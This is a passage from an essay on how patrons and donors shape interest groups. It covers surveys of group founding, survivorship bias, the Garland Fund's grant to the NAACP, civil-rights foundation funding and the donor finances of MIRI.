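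This can be consistent with the 89 per cent in Walker's table because the two surveys measured different things. If a biologist starts a group to protect rivers and a friend gives her $5,000 for printing and postage, the group belongs in Walker's 89 per cent because it had outside help at the start. It also belongs in Nownes and Neeley's majority because she is an independent entrepreneur. If a foundation instead decides that rivers need a lobby and hires the biologist to run it, the patron started the group. Walker's questionnaire recorded both cases as outside help.

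Walker's own figures suggest that start-up money from friends was common. Among citizen groups that formed after 1945, 68 per cent had start-up gifts from individuals, 39 per cent had foundation grants and 10 per cent had government grants. (A group could have more than one of these.) Walker described the individual gifts as large, but his figures don't separate millionaires' gifts from friends' gifts. Nownes and Neeley concluded that entrepreneurs and their friends were the driving force behind most new groups. There is therefore good evidence that most citizen groups needed someone else's money to begin, but only weak evidence that most of them were the patron's idea.

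Researchers still disagree over how much money a founder needs. Walker thought most groups required a lot of capital, and that a citizen group needed a fairly large staff from the start to have any chance of reaching supporters who were scattered across the country and didn't know one another. Nownes and Neeley found start-up costs so low that almost any kind of group might form at any time. They also thought the free-rider problem didn't trouble most new groups.

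This last point fits Olson's view of small groups, since three or four keen friends may split a start-up bill of $5,000. Free riding becomes a problem later, when the group has to raise $200,000 a year for salaries and rent. Patrons may therefore matter most after the first year or two. Even Nownes and Neeley listed increased activity by patrons among the reasons public interest groups had multiplied, along with wealth, education and rapid social change.

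The founders' answers also lend some support to Truman's explanation, which Berry had challenged. Nownes and Neeley report that many founders acted in response to a specific event or series of events. A disturbance may prompt one person to start a group even if it does little to make thousands of people join. Truman and Salisbury would then both be right about the same group, and a survey that treats their explanations as alternatives may credit the entrepreneur with something that the event set off.

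### Donors who don't stand to benefit

A few years before Walker's survey, the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald (1977) had proposed an explanation for why an outsider's money would matter so much to a group with thousands of potential members. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, they were willing to assume that any society always has enough discontent to support a movement. If so, discontent can't explain why a movement appears in one decade and not another, and researchers need to explain where the money and labour come from and who organises them. They called this approach resource mobilisation.

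McCarthy and Zald also thought that entrepreneurs and organisations could define grievances, or even create them. Their example was the campaign for Medicare. The elderly needed money for medical care, but they joined groups to lobby for it only after a bill was before Congress. A lobbying group set up by the main American union federation then organised them, partly to answer the doctors' association, which had said old people weren't complaining.

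In their theory, adherents are people who believe in a cause, and constituents are people who give it money or time. The theory also distinguishes people who would gain directly if the cause succeeded from those who wouldn't. A "conscience constituent" gives without expecting any direct gain. Examples include a city lawyer who sends $20 to the campaign for farm price supports and the northern white liberals who backed the civil rights movement in the South.

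People with the worst grievances are often the poorest, so a group that relies on them can't raise much money. McCarthy and Zald predicted that groups would form where sympathetic outsiders had money to spare, even if the beneficiaries had little. They said that this in a sense "turns Olson on his head", because rich sympathisers give an entrepreneur a reason to organise them. Sympathisers can still free ride, since their $20 changes the outcome no more than a beneficiary's does. The sociologist William Gamson argued on similar grounds that a group has as much trouble keeping sympathisers as beneficiaries.

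McCarthy and Zald replied that outsiders and beneficiaries have different ties to the group. Outsiders tend to care about several causes at once, and many know the group only through its letters. They can leave without letting down anyone they have met. Bringing them into local branches with the beneficiaries would create friendships, but McCarthy and Zald predicted that it would also create conflict, because their backgrounds are so different.

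Outside money also changes who does the work. A group with a large income can hire lobbyists, accountants and fundraisers instead of depending on its beneficiaries' labour. It may still recruit beneficiaries, because legislators want to hear from the people a law would help and because a group has trouble claiming to speak for people it doesn't include. If enough such groups exist, people can make a career of moving between them.

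The groups then compete for the same donors. A donor who pays to change a law for someone else can seldom tell what the money achieved, whereas a farmer can judge whether fertiliser advice was any good. So groups advertise by publicising their low overheads, printing handsome brochures and recruiting film stars. New groups tend to pick a narrow speciality that no rival has claimed, while older ones have the advantage of a known name and a mailing list. George Wiley, for example, presented his National Welfare Rights Organization as a group for black welfare recipients, apparently in part because other civil rights groups had already divided up the rest of the field.

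McCarthy and Zald expected income from donors who give by post to be unstable. Whether it is depends partly on whether donors decide independently. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 people each send $20 a year, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of not renewing. The group loses about $40,000 of its $200,000, and in 19 years out of 20 the loss is within about $1,600 of that figure, so a director can plan for it. A single foundation that pays the whole $200,000 and has the same one-in-five chance of leaving also costs the group $40,000 a year on average, but in any given year the group loses either nothing or the full $200,000.

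Having thousands of postal donors protects a group much less if they all react to the same events than if they decide independently. A recession, or a more exciting cause in the news, can make thousands of them stop giving at once. McCarthy and Zald compared such gifts to spending on things people can easily do without, which falls when money is tight.

McCarthy and Zald offered most of this as hypotheses and took their examples mainly from the American left. Walker's survey supports them on the importance of outside money. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, was more critical of the entrepreneurial part of the theory as an explanation of the movements of the 1960s and 1970s. He argued that whether people can be mobilised depends mainly on how well organised they already are. If so, a clever founder with a rich backer will still struggle where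 potential supporters share no churches, unions or similar ties.

### The groups that no survey reached

Walker could send questionnaires only to groups that existed in 1980, which left out groups that had closed and groups that someone had wanted to start but couldn't. This omission can cause survivorship bias, in which a pattern appears among the surviving groups that didn't exist among all the groups people started.

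Walker found that about half of the citizen groups alive in 1980 had formed since 1960, which could happen without a boom in foundings. Suppose that people had started the same number of groups every year for more than a century, and that 3.4 per cent of the living ones closed each year. Almost exactly half of any year's groups would still be alive 20 years later (0.966^20 ≈ 0.50), so about half of the groups alive in 1980 would have formed since 1960.

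Walker acknowledged that citizen groups probably die younger than occupational ones, but he had other evidence of growth. An earlier study had found only about 16 interest groups concerned with policy towards American Indians in 1960, and Walker counted at least 48 in 1980. The first count was made at the time, so it would include any groups that later closed. Histories of the environmental and women's movements also describe a rapid increase. The boom was therefore probably real, although the founding dates alone can't show how big it was.

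The same bias affects the figure of 89 per cent. Suppose people start 200 citizen groups, 100 with a patron's help and 100 without. If 80 of the first hundred last until the survey, but only 10 of the second, then 80 of the 90 surviving groups had a patron at the start, which is 89 per cent. In this example, half the groups started without a patron, and patrons only improved a group's chance of lasting. But a reader who saw only the 89 per cent might conclude that it is nearly impossible to start a group without one.

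The patrons may not even have affected which groups survived, because they may have picked the 80 groups with the ablest founders, which would have lasted without them. Government agencies seem to have chosen groups roughly this way, since they mostly waited until a group had a record. Walker wrote that most groups from the civil rights and peace movements that failed to find adequate patronage had disappeared by the early 1980s. But he didn't report how many groups with good patronage had also disappeared, so the comparison is incomplete.

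Nownes and Neeley probably reached most of their founders through groups that still existed, so their survey may have the same weakness. But the likely error strengthens their main finding. If groups without patrons close sooner, a survey of surviving groups will miss many independent founders, and the true majority was larger than they found.

Surveys of groups can't count the groups that never formed. Olson's unorganised consumers and migrant workers had no group to count, and there must be many would-be founders who asked for money, didn't get it and took another job. Nownes and Neeley found that public interest groups were most likely to appear on issues that interest well-educated, affluent white people. This could be because other issues lacked patrons, or because they lacked founders with the time and contacts to start a group.

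### Studying donors and failures

Walker repeated his survey in 1985 but died before finishing the book on the results, which colleagues completed as *Mobilizing Interest Groups in America* (1991). *Resources and Agendas* (Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz, 2021) highlights the book's argument that how a group raises money affects how it lobbies. Groups that rely more on patrons are much more likely to use "outside" strategies, which means appealing to the public and the press instead of dealing quietly with officials. The cause could run either way, because a group that officials won't listen to may need both publicity and a patron. Crosson and colleagues propose to pursue Walker's questions with data sources that didn't exist in his day.

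One remedy for survivorship bias is to use records from the time, which can include groups that later vanished. In *Organized Interests and American Political Development*, Tichenor and Harris complain that most theories of interest groups rest on assumptions about how the groups began that nobody has checked systematically. Their evidence comes from the Progressive Era, the decades of reform around 1900, long before the boom Walker was trying to explain.

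Researchers can also compare a success with a failure. American conservatives have built strong networks to influence state governments, while liberals' attempts have produced only weak and fragmented ones. *Explaining Liberal Policy Woes in the States* (2016) attributes much of the difference to how donors on each side behaved. This comparison is better evidence about patrons than another survey of surviving groups would be, because it includes an effort that disappointed its backers. But it covers only two sides, which differ in many ways besides their donors.

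The kind of patron may matter as well as the amount it gives. Baumgartner (1996) compared public interest groups in the United States and France. The French groups depended more on the state and often got what they wanted when officials adopted their aims. The American groups were often less influential but stronger as organisations, because they had to manage without the state. So a patron inside government may help a group achieve its aims while leaving it less able to survive on its own.

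The political scientist Steven Teles has written about the terms on which foundations give. His 2016 paper, *Foundations, Organizational Maintenance, and Partisan Asymmetry*, connects foundations with the old question of how organisations keep going, and with differences between the two parties. Teles cites a 2005 report by the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy on why nonprofits need general operating support, which a group may spend on any of its work, whereas a project grant pays for a particular task. He also cites a 2014 article by David Callahan on why so many funders fear giving general support.

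Walker's figures don't distinguish general support from project grants, though the two can have very different effects. Suppose two groups each receive $150,000 a year from a foundation. One gets it as general support, so its director can pay the rent, keep experienced staff and drop a campaign that isn't working. The other gets three project grants of $50,000, each for a report the foundation has approved. Its director has to ask the foundation before changing course, and may have no money to pay staff between reports.

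## The NAACP and its funders: whether money moved the agenda

In 1930 the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading American civil rights group of the time, won the promise of a grant far larger than any gift it had received before. The money was for lawsuits against racial segregation, and public schools soon became their main target. Before the grant, the NAACP had worked mainly against lynching, in which mobs killed people, most of them black. The lawsuits eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court ruled that states couldn't segregate public schools. Historians disagree about whether the donor moved the NAACP from one cause to the other. The NAACP and the donor both kept letters and minutes, which are better evidence on this question than a list of grants.

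### From lynching to schools

In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis dates the NAACP's big campaign against lynching to 1916. NAACP staff investigated killings, printed pamphlets and pressed presidents Woodrow Wilson and Warren Harding until both condemned lynching in public. A federal anti-lynching bill passed the House of Representatives by a two-thirds vote, then died in the Senate. In *Moore v. Dempsey* (1923), the NAACP won a Supreme Court ruling for twelve black men from Arkansas because a trial dominated by a mob isn't fair. Two weeks before that ruling, the NAACP's board was considering a legal defence fund of $25,000 to $50,000. The fund held $120 in 1923 and $1,068 a year later.

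The money for the grant came from Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate who objected to private property and had refused an inheritance of about $1 million. Roger Baldwin, founder of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), persuaded him to accept it and hand it to a board of left-wing directors, as the legal historian John Fabian Witt (2022) recounts in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*. Baldwin set up the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund, in 1922. Its only black director was James Weldon Johnson, who ran the NAACP during the 1920s.

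Garland told the directors not to use the money to control any group's policy, and at first they only answered applications. One of their earliest grants paid for the NAACP's newspaper advertisements against lynching. But by 1929 the Fund was running down its capital, and its treasurer, the lawyer Morris Ernst, complained that hardly any project excited the board. In May the directors stopped taking applications and began considering only projects that a director or one of their committees sponsored.

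Johnson, Ernst and the journalist Lewis Gannett made up the committee responsible for civil rights. That October they proposed a huge legal campaign for equal rights in schools, voting, railways and juries. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work against lynching. After other directors objected, the committee cut the plan to $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway carriages, juries and housing, with nothing for work against lynching. The board approved it by six votes to five.

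The table shows how little of the promise the NAACP collected. The last figure is Witt's and the others are from Francis.

| Date | Purpose | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1922–23 | Publicity for the anti-lynching bill | $3,365.50 granted |
| Mid-1920s | A study of school funding in the South | $5,000 granted |
| 1929 | First plan for lawsuits | $294,000–314,000 proposed |
| 1930 | Reduced plan for lawsuits | $100,000 promised |
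| 1933 | Lawsuits over schools and transport | $20,000 proposed, $10,000 approved, perhaps $10,000 more later |
| Whole campaign | Lawsuits | Barely $30,000 paid |

The stock market crash had destroyed much of the Fund's wealth, and each funding cut narrowed the plan. By 1933 only schools and transport remained. The following year Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's new full-time lawyer, judged that $10,000 couldn't support two national campaigns and chose schools. So the NAACP's own counsel made the final decision to focus on schools alone, with a budget that the crash had shrunk.

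### The letters of 1930

Francis calls this "movement capture", in which private funders use money to pressure a civil rights organisation and shape its decisions. In her account, the NAACP's leaders wanted to keep fighting racial violence, but the Garland Fund made its largest gift depend on work on education. The NAACP's great Supreme Court victory of the 1920s had concerned a trial dominated by a mob, and it is hindsight that makes schools look like the obvious place to attack segregation. *Do Foundations Co-opt Civil Rights Organizations* (HistPhil, 2015) also criticises the assumption that they were.

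To gauge the NAACP's priorities, Francis read the minutes of its board meetings from 1911 to 1940, eleven a year, and counted how often the directors discussed racial violence, labour, education and voting. Racial violence came first in every year up to 1931, after which education rose sharply. The timing fits capture, but also almost any other explanation, because a board that has just taken on school lawsuits will talk about schools whoever proposed the lawsuits. The counts are more useful for the years before the grant, because they show that lynching was still the directors' main subject while the NAACP and its funder were negotiating.

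Francis's best evidence is a set of letters from March 1930 between Ernst, Johnson and Walter White, who was then running the NAACP's side of the negotiations. Ernst complained that White's delay in sending cost estimates was hurting their chances. White told Johnson that earlier memoranda had covered the costs. Johnson advised him to see Ernst, who might have something in mind that he hadn't spelled out, and added that Ernst probably wanted the "legalistic" plans, "but you ought to make ours". White then offered to give Ernst what he wanted if Ernst would only say what it was. Two weeks later he sent a draft along the lines Ernst had suggested and said he had "no pride of authorship".

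These letters strongly suggest that White did not write the proposal freely. But they are better evidence of Ernst's influence than of any pressure to focus on schools. In the passages Francis quotes, the men argue over costs and over what Ernst has in mind, and nobody mentions education. The cases White wanted to emphasise were about voting.

Francis also reads a memo from January 1930 as a sign that White disapproved of the new plan, because his list of the NAACP's work put *Moore v. Dempsey* first and left out education. But Johnson had asked him what the NAACP was doing for black labour. *Moore* arose from an attack on Arkansas sharecroppers who were organising a union, so it belonged at the top of such a list, and White had no particular reason to include schools.

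A smaller dispute gives clearer evidence that the donor steered the NAACP. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, *The Crisis*, complained in June 1930 that the Fund's board had deliberately shut the magazine out of the grant. White replied that his draft had included money for it, but that the item had been "excluded" when the proposal went to the Fund's board. His reply records what the NAACP asked for before the donor's side changed it. Nobody has produced a similar draft showing that White gave priority to lynching and Ernst changed it to schools.

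### Who was using whom?

Witt first answered Francis in a published exchange, where he argued that the NAACP had coopted the Fund. His evidence starts earlier than hers, in November 1924, when Du Bois applied to the Fund for money to study unequal schools in the South. The next month Johnson wrote that help for black schools would bring black workers into the industrial world more quickly. If the NAACP's leaders were proposing work on schools five years before the Fund stopped taking applications, Ernst can't have given them the idea in 1930.

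In Witt's account, they also worked out how to sell it to the Fund. The Fund's main purpose was to help organised labour, but it had achieved little. Strikes it supported had failed, and a socialist newspaper to which it gave $55,000 had closed within months. Johnson and Ernst told the other directors that more money for unions would be wasted until America dealt with race, because employers could break strikes by using black workers whom white unions had shut out. Better schools, they argued, would strengthen those workers' position. On this reading, the Fund changed its priorities at least as much as the NAACP did.

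The idea that the Fund wanted education and the NAACP gave way is also weakened by how broadly the directors used the word "education". Francis cites statements from 1924 that rank it high among the Fund's interests. But the policy paper she quotes was about propaganda for economic and social emancipation, and the Fund spent about a fifth of its money on workers' education, such as labour colleges. It also described its first grant for the anti-lynching advertisements as support for an "educational campaign". An interest in education in this sense is poor evidence that the directors wanted to sue southern school boards.

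The Fund was divided. Baldwin, its dominant figure, opposed the NAACP grant. According to Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, the Communists on the board and their sympathisers preferred to support groups that treated black southerners as a nation entitled to self-determination. One changed vote would have stopped the grant. The 1929 rule had also given more power to insiders such as Johnson, who helped write the plan as a member of the donor's committee and then advised White, as a colleague at the NAACP, on how to respond to it.

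Francis sees Johnson as a lone black director who had to be careful with more powerful white colleagues, while Witt sees a capable strategist. Both can cite a report that Johnson wrote for the Fund in April 1924. He made five recommendations, beginning with more money against lynching, then a legal defence fund, and ending with a fair share of public school money. Francis calls the last an afterthought that catered to the Fund's interests. The report suggests that in 1924 Johnson would have preferred to spend the money on fighting lynching, but also that he had already thought of school funding.

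The dispute is partly about two different changes, one in the NAACP's method and the other in its target. The NAACP didn't need the Fund to teach it about lawsuits. It had taken *Moore* to the Supreme Court and wanted a large legal fund before Ernst wrote about the subject. *Equal Justice*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, likewise argues that black lawyers had always considered litigation an important weapon against segregation. It is much harder to say whether the Fund changed the NAACP's target.

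The hired lawyers then changed the plan again. Nathan Margold, whom the NAACP engaged to design the campaign, considered suing for equal spending on black and white schools. He concluded that this would mean endless trials, each about the finances of a different district, so he proposed attacking compulsory segregation itself. If black and white children shared a school, officials would find it harder to underfund one group. Goluboff (2025), in *Putting labor, civil rights, and civil liberties at the center of the American story*, recalls using Margold's report mainly as evidence that the NAACP took little interest in black workers, while Witt reads it as part of a plan to improve their economic position.

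Witt has since moved away from asking who coopted whom, and now describes "mutual remaking", in which civil rights and labour groups around the Fund changed one another through argument. This may well be true, but it is difficult to test, because almost any long relationship between a donor and a group would change both in some way.

### Guessing what a donor wants

Steering, as defined earlier, covers both open requests from donors and anticipation, when a group acts on the reaction it expects before any donor asks. The NAACP case shows why it helps to separate the two. Ernst steered openly when he told White what to put in a draft. Du Bois may have applied for a study of schools in 1924 because he thought it the most urgent subject, because he thought the Fund would like it, or for both reasons, and his application would look the same in each case.

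A small calculation shows how little an application can reveal. Say a group can send a donor only one proposal, and both of its ideas would cost the same. It gives a successful lynching project a value of 1 and a successful schools project a value of v. If p_L and p_S are the chances that the donor will accept each one, the group does better to propose schools whenever

p_S × v > p_L, which means v > p_L / p_S

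If a proposal for work against lynching has a 10 per cent chance of being funded and one for schools has a 50 per cent chance, the group should propose schools as long as v, the value it places on the schools work relative to the work against lynching, is above 0.2. An outsider who sees the proposal learns only that the group values the schools work at least a fifth as much as the work against lynching. The donor doesn't have to say anything to influence the choice, and it may sincerely believe that it is supporting the group's own priorities.

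Selection, by contrast, changes nobody's priorities. The Fund's first grants to the NAACP are the clearest example here, since the anti-lynching campaign was running well before the Fund existed. Its funding of the legal method was probably selection too. The memo on costs and the loss of *The Crisis*'s money look like open steering. The NAACP may have turned to schools because it anticipated what the Fund wanted, or because it sincerely changed its strategy. These explanations are at least as plausible as an order from Ernst.

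Records of how the NAACP spent its members' dues could narrow this down, because that money came without the Fund's conditions. So could its proposals to donors with no interest in labour or education. If those proposals kept putting lynching first through 1930, Francis's case would be stronger. If schools were becoming a higher priority in them too, the Fund would look much less important.

The NAACP's conduct after the crash partly tests whether money moved its agenda. If it had turned to schools only for the $100,000, it had good reason to turn back when most of the money failed to arrive, but it carried on for more than twenty years. In 1933 White protested when the Fund's cuts removed other parts of the 1930 plan. But a grant can have effects after the donor stops paying. By then the NAACP had Margold's report, and soon it had Houston, who was recruiting and training lawyers for the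 work. It also kept lobbying Congress against lynching, though Francis says the school lawsuits absorbed most of its resources. The NAACP's persistence is good evidence that it came to believe in the campaign, but not of who started it.

### When a donor is hard to refuse

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik gave the standard account of resource dependence in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They stressed how much an organisation needs what a funder provides, how freely the funder can decide who gets it and how the recipient uses it, and how hard the funder is to replace.

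For a grant, one can put the expected cost of refusing a donor's request as

q × (G − R)

where G is the size of the grant, R is the amount the group could raise elsewhere to replace it, and q is the increase in the chance of losing the grant because the group refused. Take a grant of $150,000 and a refusal that raises the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points. A group that could replace $120,000 has an expected loss of $6,000. If it could replace nothing, the expected loss is $30,000, and its director will listen more carefully.

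The number of alternative funders affects R. The donor's discretion affects q, because a donor that decides renewals case by case can drop a group for being difficult more easily than one that follows published rules. Grant length matters too, because a donor bound by contract to pay for five years has little to threaten the group with in the second year. With one-year grants, the director is always a few months from the next decision and has less time to find another funder if it goes badly.

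The NAACP had few alternatives to the Garland Fund. Francis found that before the fund's support, no foundation had backed the NAACP and no individual had given it $1,000 or more, because rich donors thought it too radical. The more cautious National Urban League had money from five foundations. The Garland Fund's 1930 pledge was over 90 times what the NAACP's legal fund had held in 1924. Francis argues that capture is most likely when an organisation is young and funders are scarce, or when its finances are unstable.

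Other facts point the other way. The NAACP raised most of its ordinary income through its members, so refusing the grant would have meant giving up an expansion, not closing. The Fund was also spending the last of its money, so it was unlikely to have a later grant to withhold. It instead kept control through a joint committee that oversaw the spending, on which the Fund had three members and the NAACP two, one of whom was Johnson.

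The Fund also needed the NAACP. Its directors wanted to finish with something worthwhile after years of disappointment, and few groups could run a national legal campaign. The committee told them that the NAACP got more done per dollar than anyone else in the field, and dismissed the ACLU, Baldwin's own organisation, as "a spendthrift bunch of wastrels". The Fund had a deadline and no second choice, which may be why White felt able to keep Ernst waiting.

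### Militants and moderates in the 1960s

The board that gave the NAACP its grant could instead have funded groups close to the Communist Party. Herbert Haines later asked whether more radical groups generally help moderate ones raise money. He called the ways radicals help or harm moderates "radical flank effects". Many people assumed the effect was harmful, because militants might frighten white donors away from the whole movement.

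In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Haines tested whether militancy drove donors away from moderate groups, using the finances of seven major civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970. He measured "exogenous income", or money from outside supporters. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Morgan's 1990 review of Haines's later book, lists the sources of this income as individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations, government and miscellaneous organisations such as social clubs. If militancy drove donors away, the moderates' outside income should have fallen as parts of the movement turned to black power and riots spread through the cities.

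Funding for civil rights groups rose overall. Moderate groups, especially the National Urban League, gained most in the later 1960s, while the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and other groups that had become more militant lost support. Haines concluded that radicals had made moderates more attractive to donors, particularly foundations and corporations that now wanted to deal with a respectable group.

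These income figures are strong evidence against a general collapse in giving, but weaker evidence that militants caused the increase. Fourteen years of annual totals can't rule out other causes, such as the major civil rights laws, federal spending on poverty and economic growth of the same period. Some of the moderates' gain may also have come from donors who switched from groups they no longer liked, though not all of it, because total outside income rose too. Comparing donors who felt threatened by militancy with similar donors who didn't would test the effect more directly. Income figures also can't show whether the moderates changed their aims to get the money.

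### Did the foundations lead or follow?

In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert examined the role of donors in the civil rights movement. They compared the timing of foundation grants with the record of protest, and looked at which organisations received the money. McCarthy and Zald had argued that outside money and paid-staff organisations play a large part in creating movements. If that applied to civil rights, the grants should have come before the great wave of protest.

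Jenkins and Eckert found that foundations mostly followed the movement rather than led it. Black churches, colleges and local groups had built it, and large-scale foundation support arrived after it had already caused national upheaval. The grants then went mainly to moderate organisations with professional staff. Jenkins and Eckert argued that this channelled the movement towards less disruptive work, although they didn't blame the foundations for its decline. Professional groups could also help to secure gains that protesters had won.

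Grants can't have caused the protests that preceded them, but the timing doesn't show what the donors wanted. A foundation might give after a riot out of fear, out of sympathy, or because the riot had drawn its attention to a problem. The study followed the movement as a whole, so it couldn't establish whether a particular organisation changed course to please a donor.

Donors can change a movement's agenda by choosing which groups to fund, without steering any of them. In a hypothetical movement of ten groups with $100,000 each, five protest and five go to court. If foundations then give another $1 million, all of it to the five that go to court, litigation rises from half of the movement's spending to three-quarters, although every group is still doing what it did before.

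The Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s may have moved the agendas of civil rights groups. Ford supported dozens of them, but by far the largest sums went to two, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which quotes a Ford officer's preference for "rational" and "constructive" programmes. The Center describes this as an example of Francis's movement capture, though it is selection rather than steering unless the groups became moderate to get Ford's money. Francis cites a better example of possible steering. *Black Awakening in Capitalist America* (1969), by Robert Allen, argued that Ford's money moved the Congress of Racial Equality from black power towards black capitalism, though Ford may have paid for a change that was already under way.

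## MIRI and the Future of Life Institute: founders with a few large donors

The NAACP could have turned down the Garland Fund because its members paid for most of its ordinary work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), two of the oldest AI safety groups, have never had members' dues. Both are 501(c)(3) charities that depend on determined founders and a few rich people, several of whom made their money in cryptocurrency. MIRI has had to ask its donors for money repeatedly, though with one long break, while FLI received a single gift so large that it could almost stop fundraising.

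### MIRI's changes of course

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for AI. According to Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, it first aimed to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. In 2005 it turned to the dangers of AGI. MIRI (2025) left out the original aim when it gave a short history of itself in an appeal for donations, writing that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was research on how to build AI smarter than people without a catastrophe.

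Campos and Schiff attribute the change in 2005 to the staff, who realised that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might cause human extinction. If so, the change began with the founder and his colleagues rather than with donors. Their account is retrospective and relies on a 2015 article, and organisations tend to remember their own changes of mind as discoveries. Still, MIRI's best-known donor, the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, is an unlikely source of the idea. Thiel was MIRI's lead donor around 2010. Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, the first AI company with the stated mission of building AGI, and Thiel became its first investor. He probably would not have invested in DeepMind if he had feared AGI enough to push MIRI into opposing it.

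MIRI then spent more than fifteen years mainly on research, which it asked its supporters to fund. Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, reported that a summer drive had raised $631,957 from 263 donors, MIRI's biggest total so far. A drive in 2016 raised $589,248 from 251 donors, $160,000 short of its target. Other gifts soon filled the gap, but MIRI said it was still fairly short of money and that winter donations would affect how many people it hired.

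Cryptocurrency then made some of MIRI's supporters very rich. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve donors who have each given at least $500,000. Three are anonymous investors in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. The list also includes Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, Jed McCaleb, who developed two other currency systems, the Thiel Foundation, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It doesn't state how much each donor gave. A comment in the forum thread *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell* puts Buterin's 2021 gift to MIRI at about $4 million.

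MIRI received so much funding in 2020 and 2021 that it held no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. Its revenue peaked at $25.6 million in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)*, a partly automated reference page. The page's figures from later tax filings are much lower, at about $1.9 million for 2023 and $1.5 million for 2024.

During those lean years MIRI changed course again, announcing a new strategy in 2024. It now tries to persuade the public and governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *Financial Statements* show that between 2024 and 2025 research spending fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million, while outreach spending rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million and advertising spending rose from $250 to $350,309.

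There is little sign that donors prompted MIRI's move into communications and policy. In 2024 MIRI received about $0.6 million in gifts and grants and spent $6.5 million, so it was living on savings and investment income. In its 2025 appeal, it wrote that it couldn't tell how many past funders would support the new work. A group trying to please its donors would presumably have asked them before spending nearly two years on the new strategy.

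Events probably mattered more here than in 2005. Campos and Schiff note that AI risk became mainstream only after the public began using generative AI, which gave a campaign an audience it would have lacked ten years earlier. The leaders still chose how to respond, and the gifts of 2020 and 2021 let them do so without asking anybody.

### An appeal to millions

MIRI tries to keep two years' spending in reserve. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it set out to raise the missing $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which backs work on large-scale risks, offered to match the first $1.6 million dollar for dollar.

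MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave $1.8 million. Matching funds brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57 per cent of the goal. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Moskovitz gave 61 per cent of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised in those few months, and the 350 people gave 11 per cent.

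By MIRI's count, millions of people had watched interviews with Yudkowsky or Soares. Yet the drive attracted only about 90 more donors than the one in 2015, when hardly anyone had heard of MIRI. Some viewers may have given at other times, and many surely disagreed with what they heard. Still, Olson would have predicted roughly this result for a group whose success would benefit everyone.

Olson had considered that an almost infinite benefit might make even a tiny share of it worth paying for. With MIRI's figures, one can check whether this rescues a purely selfish donor. Suppose she values her own life at $10 million and gives $5,000, which is close to the average gift in 2025. She comes out ahead only if her gift lowers her chance of dying by more than

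5,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. But MIRI's annual budget is 1,600 times her gift. If every $5,000 had the same effect, the budget would have to lower the risk by 80 percentage points (1,600 × 0.0005 = 0.8). Even someone certain that AI would otherwise kill her would find it hard to believe that.

The calculation changes if she cares about strangers. If she values each of eight billion other lives at only $1, MIRI's whole budget need only lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point to be worth spending. So fear for her own life can't explain her gift, but the size of the catastrophe can if she is at least slightly altruistic.

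### What supporters get

In Salisbury's exchange theory, people support a group because of what they get from its founder. MIRI's founders offered ideas rather than material benefits such as insurance or fertiliser. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to think more clearly, and a community grew up around them on a shared blog called LessWrong. Its members, usually called rationalists, admire careful argument, calculation and a willingness to accept unwelcome conclusions. Someone who felt out of place elsewhere could find friends there and earn a reputation by arguing well. Campos and Schiff report that critics have described AI safety as close to a monoculture, partly because of this community's influence.

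Unlike the Farm Bureau's insurance, these benefits are free. A reader can study the essays, make friends and win arguments on LessWrong for years without giving MIRI a dollar. Because the benefits aren't selective incentives, they can't solve the free-rider problem in the way Salisbury had in mind. McCarthy and Zald's distinction between adherents, who believe in a cause, and constituents, who give it resources, fits better. The essays and the community turned readers into adherents, and a few of them later had money to give. The founders gave their work away in the hope that some readers would become rich and donate, which was plausible because many readers work in technology.

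MIRI does reserve one benefit for contributors, public thanks, which it offers to anyone who gives $5,000 or more. This may attract some mid-sized donors, but it can't have motivated the three anonymous Ethereum investors. They might have enjoyed the private esteem of MIRI's staff, but no public record would show that.

That leaves purpose, the satisfaction of helping to prevent a disaster. As with the farm groups, a defender of exchange theory can attribute any gift to this satisfaction once someone has made it. The match offers a way to test the idea. Let v be the value to a donor of each extra dollar in MIRI's budget, and g the satisfaction she gets from giving a dollar, whatever it achieves. She gives if

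v + g > 1 without a match, or 2v + g > 1 with one

If v is 0.4 and g is 0.3, she gives only if her gift is matched. But if she gives purely for the satisfaction of giving, v is zero and the match makes no difference. So if matches bring in more money, at least some donors care about results as well as the act of giving.

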